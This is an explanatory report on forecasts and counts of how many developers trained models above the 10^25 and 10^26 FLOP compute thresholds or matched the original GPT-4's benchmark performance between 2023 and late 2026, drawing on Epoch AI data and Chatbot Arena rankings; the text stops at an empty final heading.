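# How many developers would reach GPT-4-class AI: the forecasts of 2023 and 2024 and what happened

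## What the forecasts counted

OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, presented it that day as another move in a heated race among technology companies. Over the next two years, researchers, regulators, company leaders and forecasting platforms made forecasts that bear on how many other organizations would train a comparable model. Some forecast a number of companies. Many more gave a cost curve, a count of models or a guess about whom a new law would cover, and getting a number of companies from these requires extra assumptions.

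The number of developers matters for risk because a company's caution binds only that company. Three careful developers are enough if only three can build a model with some dangerous ability, but not if thirty can. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) expected coordination to get harder as more actors became able to train such models. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) thought industry self-regulation was unlikely to be enough.

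### Training compute

Most of the forecasts rely on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform in training a model. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. It is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likens training compute to the distance a car has covered, so FLOP per second would correspond to the car's speed.

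Developers often keep the total to themselves, but outsiders can work it out if they know the size of the model and of its training data. The rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a large database of AI models, explains the 6 in *Estimation*. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working backwards to adjust the parameters takes about four more. In its guidelines for AI companies, the European Commission (2025) applies the rule to a small language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

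The rule assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. Some models, known as mixtures of experts, use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. A model with a huge total parameter count can therefore use fairly modest compute. When a developer discloses neither parameter nor token counts, compute can be estimated from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, how long they ran, their top speed, and the share of that speed they reach in practice (typically 30–50% in large runs, according to Epoch AI).

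People also differ on what to count as training compute. As *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains, most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long stage in which the model learns from broad data. The EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning, which is later training on narrower data, and the generation of synthetic training data. Including these can push a model over a compute threshold that its final pre-training run alone falls just short of.

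### Why GPT-4 became the yardstick

GPT-4 takes in text and images and produces text. In March 2023, it stood out for the size of its lead over other models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives it a score of 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5, the company's previous model. The best outside system scored 75.2%, even after being tuned for the test.

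The more famous result was a simulated bar exam, on which OpenAI placed GPT-4 around the top 10% of test-takers. That result has held up less well. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) cites a reanalysis by Martinez that put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of people sitting the July exam, but only the 45th among qualified attorneys. A raw score on a fixed set of questions is a more stable threshold for counting developers than a percentile, which depends on the people chosen for comparison.

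OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's parameter count, training compute or hardware details, citing competition and safety. Rivals and forecasters therefore had to rely on its test scores and an outside estimate of its training compute. From the likely hardware and training time, Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 280 times the Commission's small example. Epoch AI's documentation uses GPT-4 as an example of a "Speculative" estimate, the least precise of its three grades, for which the 90% range extends to a factor of about 31 in either direction. The true figure could therefore be below 10^25 FLOP, which forecasters often treat as GPT-4's level.

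Even so, GPT-4 remained a yardstick. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the whole model series, calls GPT-4 a new public benchmark in performance and in how companies report it. In December 2025, Lee still used GPT-4 as a unit of size in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, writing that a Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month.

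### Passing a compute threshold and matching GPT-4

A forecaster could use "reaching GPT-4" to mean that a company had passed a compute threshold, a fixed amount of training compute such as 10^25 FLOP. The phrase could also mean that the company had a GPT-4-class model, one as good as the original GPT-4 on some stated test, regardless of its training compute.

Two thresholds for training compute come up repeatedly. The 10^25 FLOP threshold comes from Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which presumes that any general-purpose model above it has "high impact capabilities" and so puts extra duties on its developer. The 10^26 FLOP threshold comes from US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report on models above it until the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* revoked the order in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used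 about twice the EU threshold and a fifth of the US one. Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10^26 FLOP in July 2023, noting that it was perhaps more than any model had used by then.

A developer can pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP without matching GPT-4, or match GPT-4 with less compute than the threshold. Suppose a company spends its first year training a 300-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens of badly filtered web text. This takes about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but the model scores only 78% on MMLU, which is below GPT-4's level. The next year, with better data and a better training recipe, the company trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. This takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the model scores 88%, which matches GPT-4. The first model alone would place the company only in a count of developers above 10^25 FLOP, and the second alone would place it only in a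 count of GPT-4-class developers.

Regulators also use compute as a stand-in for capability. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can put a model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the same category as the most advanced models if its capabilities or impact match theirs, and a company whose model is above the threshold can argue that it doesn't belong in that category.

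Compute and performance are less separate in the data than in these definitions. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often estimates training compute from test scores, using curves fitted to models with known compute. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of a compute threshold. For Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. Some entries in a compute count are therefore based on test scores. The method probably overestimates compute for newer models, since they tend to need less of it to reach the same score.

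### Models, developers and variants

A count of models is a poor guide to the number of developers. OpenAI made eight of the 33 models that Epoch AI had placed at or above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, including GPT-4 and the video generator Sora. A forecast of rapid growth in models could therefore be scored as correct even if no new company had reached that threshold.

A developer here means an organization that trains its own model from scratch rather than adapting somebody else's. Meta, for instance, let anyone download the trained parameters of its Llama 3.1 405B, and other groups have fine-tuned it into many variants, but Epoch AI counts only the original. Epoch AI's projections of future model counts likewise include only notable models (ones that meet criteria such as high cost, wide use or record results) that came from a new training run.

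Under the European Commission's rule, a company that modifies an existing model takes on the duties of a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model the size of GPT-4, that threshold would be about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to use far less.

It is not always clear which models from a single company should count as separate. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 as separate entries, although it thinks OpenAI probably built them on a model at least as capable as its earlier GPT-4o. A stricter count might group them with the model they were built on. That would lower the number of models but not the number of developers, which is a decent reason to prefer developer counts where a forecast allows it.

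### A moving frontier and a fixed level

Two seemingly opposite expectations recurred in the forecasts of 2023 and 2024. One was that training costs were rising so fast that only a handful of developers could keep up, and the other was that costs were falling, so many would be able to build GPT-4-class models.

There was evidence both that training leading models was getting more expensive and that matching earlier results was getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimated that training costs had grown 2.4-fold a year, based on 45 models that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they came out. Pilz and colleagues pointed out that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They also cited the company Mosaic's claim to have matched GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, for a tenth of the price two years later. Anderljung and colleagues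 observed that other groups commonly reproduced or beat a newly announced result within one to two years.

These findings are compatible because the 2.4-fold growth describes the frontier, meaning whichever models are the most compute-intensive at a given date, while the $5 classifier concerns a fixed level of performance.

Pilz and colleagues set this out in a small model. Money turns into performance in two steps. Hardware prices determine how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency determines how much performance those operations yield:

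performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h stands for the hardware step and f_a for the algorithmic step. As both improve over time, any given level of performance gets cheaper, so more organizations can afford it. The paper calls this the access effect. Any given budget also buys more performance, so the biggest spenders pull ahead again, which is the performance effect. Both terms come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which made the same argument about training data.

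Suppose a frontier training run costs $100 million today and that cost grows 2.4-fold a year, while the cost of matching today's frontier halves every year (a rate invented for this example). After three years, a frontier run costs about $1.4 billion and a model at today's level costs $12.5 million. A company with a steady $50 million to spend never trains a frontier model, but it can reach today's level after one year. Someone who predicted "a handful" of developers and someone who predicted "dozens" could both be right, if the first meant developers at the frontier and the second meant developers that had reached today's level.

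Only half of the access effect applies to a fixed compute threshold. Cheaper chips let more companies afford 10^25 FLOP. Better algorithms don't make 10^25 FLOP cheaper, but they let a company match GPT-4 with less compute, which may remove its reason to use that much. Other things equal, the cost of matching GPT-4 should therefore fall faster than the cost of passing the threshold, and more developers should match GPT-4 than pass the threshold.

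A company that could afford to train a GPT-4-class model might still not do so. The simple version of the model assumes that everyone has the same access to new algorithms, which Pilz and colleagues doubted. OpenAI had published details of its architecture, data and methods for GPT-2 in 2019, but published almost none for GPT-4. Newcomers might have to rediscover what the leaders already knew, and they would need skilled engineers to do it. A company can more easily pay to use a rival's model, or download an open-weight one, whose trained parameters are free for anyone to copy. It then has the capability without being a developer, and has less reason to become one.

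## Developers that passed fixed compute thresholds

By mid-2025, 12 developers had trained at least one model with 10^25 FLOP or more. This count comes from grouping the 33 models that Epoch AI had placed at or above that threshold by developer. Epoch AI lists models individually, so it did not produce this count or the developer counts for other dates below.

| Developer | Based in | Models | Highest estimate (FLOP) |
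|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | 8 | 6.4 × 10^25 (GPT-4.5) |
| Google | US | 6 | 5.0 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) |
| Anthropic | US | 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 (Claude Opus 4) |
| Meta | US | 2 | 5.2 × 10^25 (Llama 4 Behemoth) |
| xAI | US | 2 | 4.6 × 10^26 (Grok-3) |
| Zhipu | China | 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 (GLM-4-Plus) |
| Mistral | France | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 (Mistral Large 2) |
| Inflection | US | 2 | 1.0 × 10^25 (Inflection-2) |
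| ByteDance | China | 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 (Doubao-pro) |
| NVIDIA | US | 1 | 1.8 × 10^25 (Nemotron-4 340B) |
| Huawei | China | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 (Pangu Ultra) |
| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 (Metabrain) |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models. None of the other nine developers made more than two.

### Finding the models

Epoch AI checked all recent releases from the companies it knew had enough hardware to train at this scale: Google, Meta, Microsoft (which ended up with no model on the list), OpenAI, xAI, NVIDIA and ByteDance. For lesser-known developers, it relied mostly on test scores. It looked for models that did at least as well on common benchmarks and leaderboards as the weakest of three models above the threshold (the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra). For Chinese models, it used two Chinese leaderboards and a lower standard, checking any model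 that beat those trained with just under 10^25 FLOP. It also looked at the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

If an obscure company used 10^25 FLOP to train a model that scored well below GPT-4, a search by test scores could easily miss it. The list is therefore probably more complete for models that score as well as GPT-4 than for models trained with that much compute.

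Video generators have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly under 10^25 FLOP. Users preferred the output of OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2, and both companies had plenty of chips, so Epoch AI included both models on its list. It found no image, audio, biology or game-playing models at this scale.

### Estimating undisclosed compute

Only for Inflection-2 did Epoch AI take the total straight from the developer's announcement. For the rest it used whatever evidence it could get:

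- For seven models, including Llama 3.1 405B and Pangu Ultra, it had the parameter count and the amount of training data, which is enough for the 6 × parameters × tokens rule.
- For Grok-2 it worked from hardware and training time, as it had for GPT-4, and drew on public statements by xAI and its owner, Elon Musk.
- For Mistral Large it took the known cost of training and the price that a cloud provider, Scaleway, charged for chips. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars, which Epoch AI turned into a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.
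- For several others, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, it inferred compute from benchmark scores.

Eight entries, including o3, Sora and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no compute figure. Epoch AI judged that they were probably above the threshold, based on their performance and their developers' resources.

For the benchmark method, Epoch AI fits a separate S-shaped curve for each test, reads off the compute that corresponds to the model's score, and takes the median of the estimates. Newer models tend to perform better for the same amount of compute, so it fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

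The average error in Epoch AI's check of this method, the factor of 2.2 mentioned earlier, has a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was 4.6 times too high. An error affects the count only if it puts a model on the wrong side of the threshold. This happened twice, with Qwen-2.5 72B and with a mid-sized Llama 3 model that used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP but was estimated at 2.0 × 10^25. Both estimates were above 10^25 FLOP when the true figures were below it, so the method probably inflates the model count a little.

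This problem affects the developer count less, because no developer is on the list because of benchmark scores alone. Anthropic comes closest, but even the low end of the cost-based compute range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is above the threshold.

### How firm the count of 12 is

Dropping the weakest entries changes the model count a lot and the developer count much less.

| Version of the list | Models | Developers |
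|---|---|---|
| All entries | 33 | 12 |
| Without the ten "Speculative" entries | 23 | 12 |
| Without Llama 4 Behemoth, still in training at the time | 32 | 12 |
| Without models at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP or below | 28 | 9 |
| Without any of these | 17 | 9 |

The speculative entries all belong to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which also have firmer entries and so stay on the list without them. Meta also stays on the list because of Llama 3.1 405B.

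Without the borderline models, Inflection, Huawei and Aramco drop out of the count. Inflection is the hardest of the three to classify. It reported using 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2, which is exactly the EU's threshold, but the EU's rule covers only models above it. For Inflection-2.5, the company said it had used 40% of GPT-4's compute. That would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, but Epoch AI rounded it up to 10^25 because Inflection-2.5 beat Inflection-2 on a range of tests.

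A stricter rule might count only developers with a model at least twice the threshold, which would also exclude NVIDIA and leave eight. Excluding NVIDIA seems too strict, because its figure of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP comes from a known parameter count and a known amount of data. Counting only the entries that Epoch AI grades "High-precision" is even less sensible, since it leaves seven developers and excludes OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The grade mostly reflects how much a company discloses, and the companies that use the most training compute disclose little.

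The count could also be too low, because Epoch AI identified 22 more models that it thought were below 10^25 FLOP but could not confidently rule out. If all of them were above it and each came from a new developer, the count would rise from 12 to 34. The increase must be smaller than that, because at least one of the models, the video generator Seedance, comes from ByteDance, which is already on the list. Another video generator, Kling, would add the Chinese company Kuaishou if it were above the threshold. Nine is thus a reasonable minimum for mid-2025, but the maximum is much less certain.

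### From three developers to twelve

GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) has the best series of dated model counts for the next two years, based on Epoch AI's data. Sorting the mid-2025 list by release date gives the number of developers for each count.

| Date | Models at 10^25 FLOP or more | Developers |
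|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 4 | 3 |
| End of 2024 | 24 | 11 |
| April 2025 | about 30 | 11 or 12 |
| Mid-2025 | 33 | 12 |

The four models of 2023 came from three developers: OpenAI (GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo), Inflection (Inflection-2) and Google (Gemini 1.0 Ultra). Eight more developers joined them in 2024: Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, NVIDIA, ByteDance, Zhipu and Aramco. Epoch AI estimated that companies were announcing roughly two models of this size a month that year.

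The mid-2025 list includes only 21 models released before 2025, while Kumar and Manning give 24. Epoch AI presumably revised or redated a few entries in between. If it removed some, a count of developers made at the end of 2024 might have been slightly different.

The count for a given date also tends to rise later, as more compute estimates become available. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), a survey from April 2024, had no compute estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3 models. The list later included Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which put Anthropic above the threshold as of March 2024.

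In the first half of 2025, the number of listed models grew by more than half, but the number of developers rose by only one. Of the 12 models from those months, one came from a new developer, Huawei, whose Pangu Ultra appeared in April. The other 11 came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, while the six other developers already on the list added none. By this measure, most of the growth in the number of developers had happened in 2024.

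There is no comparable figure for late 2026. In November 2026, Epoch AI's page still listed the same 33 models, the newest of them from May 2025. The underlying database has kept growing, and by Epoch AI's count it held over 3,600 models of all sizes in October 2026. A March 2026 copy on DataHub, a site that hosts datasets, has one column for models that Epoch AI estimates were trained with over 10^25 FLOP and another for models that might have been. Adding xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, brings the known total to at least 34 models from at least 12 developers, and the real number of models is surely much higher.

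### Above 10^26 FLOP

The first model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about nine times as much as Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which had the highest estimate of any earlier model on the mid-2025 list.

That list has only one other model above 10^26 FLOP, Claude Opus 4, at an estimated 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI grades this estimate as speculative and thinks the true figure is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so the model could well be below the threshold. In mid-2025, one developer had fairly clearly passed 10^26 FLOP and a second may have.

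Kumar and Manning had already counted two such models in April 2025, a month before Claude Opus 4 came out. The second may have been GPT-4.5, although the later list gives a figure of only 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for it.

The listed compute figure for GPT-4.5 may be too low. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a rough figure of $200 million for GPT-4.5's pre-training. Epoch AI separately estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, using about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At the same price per operation, $200 million buys about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the listed figure for GPT-4.5. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 earlier and may have paid more, but it would have to have paid twice as much per operation for the estimate to fall to 10^26 FLOP. Both cost figures are rough, so this is only suggestive. If it is right, OpenAI passed 10^26 FLOP in the same month as xAI.

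In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The known models above 10^26 FLOP were therefore xAI's two, probably Claude Opus 4, and possibly GPT-4.5, so one to three developers had passed that threshold. Even Grok 4's figure is uncertain, because Epoch AI derived it from what it knew about Grok-3 and from xAI's often vague public statements about how far the company had scaled up.

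### Why the 2026 counts are weak

Someone very likely trained a model larger than Grok 4 in the 14 months after its release. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth had continued from Grok 3 onwards, the largest run by September 2026 would have used around 6 × 10^27 FLOP, more than ten times the largest known figure.

A real slowdown may explain some of the gap. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, though it was better at many useful tasks. Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5. Non-disclosure probably explains much of the rest of the gap.

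Developers have the hardware for runs that outsiders never hear about. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data center, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, has the computing power of about 700,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. Each H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of its top speed, the site could do a run of 10^25 FLOP in about ten hours and a run of 10^26 FLOP in about four days. At the end of 2025, Lee expected the largest site to be able to do more than twice as many GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2026, and over 225 a month by the end of 2027. Most such capacity goes to other uses, but a 10^25 FLOP run is now small enough for developers to do as an experiment.

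Secrecy was already a problem when the models were smaller. By April 2024, Rahman and colleagues had confirmed 81 models above 10^23 FLOP and listed another 86 that might have been but lacked confirmed training details. They also warned that companies might train large models without announcing them, and left it to others to determine which organizations could do so.

Models with undisclosed training compute make the developer count less certain at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^26 FLOP. At 10^26 FLOP, these models probably belong mostly to a few well-known companies. Epoch AI tracks the chip use of five leading developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). All five very likely have enough chips for a run of that size, so five is a sensible guess for late 2026, though it is based on capacity rather than observed training runs. At 10^25 FLOP, many more companies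 could have passed the threshold without publishing enough for anyone to tell.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed, makes the counting even harder. It is part of post-training, the stage after pre-training. Until around September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI, so an outsider could ignore post-training and still estimate the total reasonably well. Reasoning models such as o1 changed this. Epoch AI cites one estimate that developers could scale up this sort of post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, if pre-training compute stayed constant, post-training compute would grow from 1% of it to 100% in eight months.

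Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. At the old ratio, post-training adds 8 × 10^22 FLOP, and the total stays below the 10^25 threshold. If post-training instead uses a third as much compute as pre-training, the total is about 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. Even if the developer published the model's parameter count and the size of its training data, an outsider who applied the usual rule would wrongly place the model below the threshold. To get the total right, the outsider would also need to know how many attempts the model generated during reinforcement learning and how much training followed from them.

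A high benchmark score in 2026 is weak evidence that a model passed 10^25 FLOP, partly because developers can now match GPT-4 with far less compute. Epoch AI declined to use benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models like o1, because the relationship between compute and scores may be different for these models. It roughly estimates that reasoning techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute.

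The counting rules also fit these models poorly. In its projections, Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and V3, the model it was built on, as a single model because R1 involved only further training of V3. That is reasonable when the further training is small, but harder to defend once it uses as much compute as the original training. It is also unclear whether the compute of a large model that generates training data for a smaller one should count towards the smaller model's total. DataHub's copy of the database has separate columns for post-training compute and for the compute used to generate such data, but filling them in depends on what developers publish.

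Regulators may eventually be able to replace much of the guesswork with a count. Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have had to notify the EU, under the rules set out in the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. A count of those notifications would still omit models trained and offered only in another jurisdiction, such as China, because, as Kumar and Manning note, the EU would not apply its rules to them.

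## Developers that matched GPT-4's performance

At the end of 2024, 18 organizations had a model that ranked above the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on the answers of anonymous chatbots. By November 2026, about 29 did. Only 11 developers had trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024. The number that matched GPT-4 depends heavily on the test, though. An index that combines many benchmarks puts only nine developers at GPT-4's level at the end of 2024.

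### Human votes

On Chatbot Arena, a user types in a prompt, sees answers from two models and picks the better one without knowing which models wrote them. Contrary Research, which studies technology companies, traces the site to a project by researchers at UC Berkeley. Its operators later renamed it LMArena and then Arena. The votes give each model a score that works much like a chess rating:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

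Two models with the same score each win half the time, and a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. The original GPT-4 is still on the leaderboard as GPT-4-0314, so readers can easily see which developers have passed it.

The main weakness of this test is that people vote for the answers they like. Long, neatly formatted or friendly answers can win without being more accurate, and many everyday prompts are too easy to separate a strong model from a decent one. On Arena's (2026) leaderboard of 22 November, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B ranks 305th of 427 models, two places above the original GPT-4. A model with about 3 billion parameters, going by its name, is very unlikely to match GPT-4's breadth of knowledge, but it may well write emails that voters prefer.

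Companies can also tune a model to win votes. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick in LMArena's rankings that differed from the one it had released. LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the version that anyone could download, which also ranks above GPT-4, so Meta's place in the count doesn't depend on the customized version.

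A published score is also likely to be too high if a company tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best result. Suppose it tests ten equally good versions, and each score has a standard error of 5 points. On average, the highest score will be nearly 8 points too high. That hardly matters for a model 100 points above GPT-4, but it could decide whether a developer whose model scores close to GPT-4 counts as having matched it.

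### Exams and combined indices

Exam-style benchmarks have right answers, so a model's style affects its score much less. On MMLU, strong models now score close together near the top, and some questions have wrong answer keys, so a difference of a point or two means little. The questions have been online since 2020, so models may have seen them in training.

A model's score also depends on how the developer runs the exam. When Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it advertised a score of 90.0% on MMLU, which would have made Gemini Ultra the first model to beat GPT-4. Google got that score by sampling 32 answers to each question. Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% with the simpler method used for GPT-4, which had scored 86.4%.

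GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, is much harder. GPT-4 did poorly on it, which leaves more room to measure improvement. But GPQA tests step-by-step scientific reasoning, so a small model with good reasoning training could beat GPT-4 on it and still be worse at most other tasks.

A combined index reduces the influence of any single flawed test. For its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI uses over 50 benchmarks and gives each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty. The expected result is roughly:

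benchmark score = S(slope × (capability − difficulty))

S is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and the slope describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker from stronger models. The scale can compare two models tested on different benchmarks, as long as results from other models link those benchmarks. On this scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The original GPT-4 scores 125.8, with an uncertainty range of 121.4 to 133.4.

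The index still includes some results that developers reported themselves, and old scores can shift slightly when Epoch AI adds new models and tests. It scores 168 models released since the start of 2023. Many smaller developers have no model among them, which is the index's biggest drawback for counting developers.

The company Artificial Analysis publishes a similar index, but replaces its tests as they become too easy for new models. This is sensible for ranking new models, but it makes them harder to compare with a model from 2023.

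### Who matched GPT-4 first

OpenAI was alone at this level for almost a year. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. (That is the date of the model version; Anthropic announced it on 4 March.) The longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

*Things we learned about LLMs in 2024* (Willison, 2024) instead names Gemini 1.5 Pro as the first match, which Google announced two weeks before Claude 3 Opus. Epoch AI has no score for the February version, but the May version scores 127.1, slightly above Claude 3 Opus at 126.9. Google may have been first if the February version was about as good. Either way, the first match came 11 to 12 months after GPT-4's release.

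Both scores are well within GPT-4's uncertainty range, so these models are better described as equal to GPT-4 than as clearly better. The evidence is stronger for later developers. Meta and Mistral reached GPT-4's level on the index in July 2024, and Alibaba did so in September. xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek followed by the end of December, bringing the total to nine developers, including OpenAI.

### The count from 2023 to 2026

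At the end of 2024, Willison counted 18 organizations with at least one model ranked above GPT-4-0314 on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, and 70 such models in total. A year earlier, he had written that no other lab had produced anything better than GPT-4.

The same rule works for later leaderboards. LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), in a copy dated 5 December 2025, lists each model's developer but not the model's name. Judging by its score and number of votes, the OpenAI model in 162nd place is almost certainly GPT-4-0314. The 161 models above it came from 26 organizations. Nine of these organizations were new since Willison's count: Moonshot, Baidu, Meituan, MiniMax, Ant Group and StepFun from China, and Microsoft, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and Inception from the US.

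Princeton University, which was on Willison's list, had dropped off. Its model's score and GPT-4's had changed, though the models themselves presumably had not. Arena's operators recalculate scores as votes come in and had also begun adjusting for length and formatting, which can reorder models with similar scores.

In November 2026, Arena ranked the original GPT-4 in 307th place. Models from 28 identifiable developers ranked above it, including Xiaomi, IBM and Prime Intellect, which were not in the December 2025 count. Another model above it, Beam 1.0, is listed without a developer and would bring the total to 29 if its developer is not already counted. The true number is probably a little higher, because Arena's page does not name most of the 112 models on its price chart. Microsoft, for instance, had a model about 100 points above GPT-4 in December 2025 but is not among the 28.

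| Date | Developers at 10^25 FLOP or more | Organizations above GPT-4 on Arena | Developers at or above GPT-4 on the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| End of 2023 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| End of 2024 | 11 | 18 | 9 |
| End of 2025 | at least 13 | 26 | 11 |
| 2026 | unknown | about 29 (November) | 12 (June) |

The first two rows include OpenAI among the developers that matched GPT-4. The ECI column comes from grouping Epoch AI's scored models by developer. Moonshot and Zhipu joined the list in 2025, and MiniMax joined in early 2026.

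Most of the difference between the last two columns comes from missing scores. The ECI has no score for the relevant models from Tencent, Cohere, Reka AI and several others on Willison's list. The two tests give conflicting results only for Amazon and Microsoft. Amazon's Nova Pro was 2 points above GPT-4 on LMArena's board in December 2025, but scores 123.7 on the ECI, just below GPT-4. Microsoft's Phi-4, which seems to be much better at exams than at conversation, scores 131.0 on the ECI, clearly above GPT-4's central estimate, but ranks 24 places below GPT-4 on Arena's latest board.

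The choice of GPT-4 version changes the counts only slightly. OpenAI's June 2023 update scores 121.7 on the ECI, about 4 points below the original. Using the update as the standard would add Amazon to the ECI count for the end of 2024, for a total of ten, and bring Princeton back into the count for the December 2025 Arena board, for a total of 27.

### Comparison with the 10^25 FLOP list

At the end of 2023, more developers had passed the compute threshold than had matched GPT-4's performance, but at the end of 2024, more had matched its performance than had passed the threshold.

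| End of 2024 | Developers |
|---|---|
| On both lists | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, NVIDIA, Zhipu |
| Only above GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Amazon, Tencent, Cohere, 01.AI, AI21 Labs, Reka AI, Nexusflow, Princeton |
| Only at 10^25 FLOP or more | ByteDance, Inflection, Aramco |

The ten organizations in the middle row mostly matched GPT-4 by using less compute than OpenAI had, or by building on another developer's model. The three in the bottom row are harder to judge because none had a model on the December 2025 board, so the votes are no evidence that they fell short of GPT-4. Huawei had no model there either, though it passed the threshold in 2025. ByteDance in particular had plenty of chips and probably belongs in any complete count.

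Some models passed the threshold without matching GPT-4. Mistral's first Mistral Large model, from February 2024, used an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and scores 120.9 on the ECI, about 5 points below GPT-4. Mistral matched GPT-4 five months later with Mistral Large 2. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B also passed the threshold but ranks eight places below GPT-4 on Arena's latest leaderboard.

Epoch AI's table for the end of 2025 adds a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released that September. This would make Alibaba the 13th developer above the threshold. Nine of the 13 were among the 26 organizations above GPT-4 on the December 2025 board. The table also puts GPT-4.5 at 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, much higher than the figure in the mid-2025 list, so OpenAI fairly likely passed 10^26 FLOP in February 2025.

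The lists may continue to differ widely, because some very capable models are trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scores 149.7 on the ECI, level with GPT-5 and 24 points above GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that its training used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Who trained their own model

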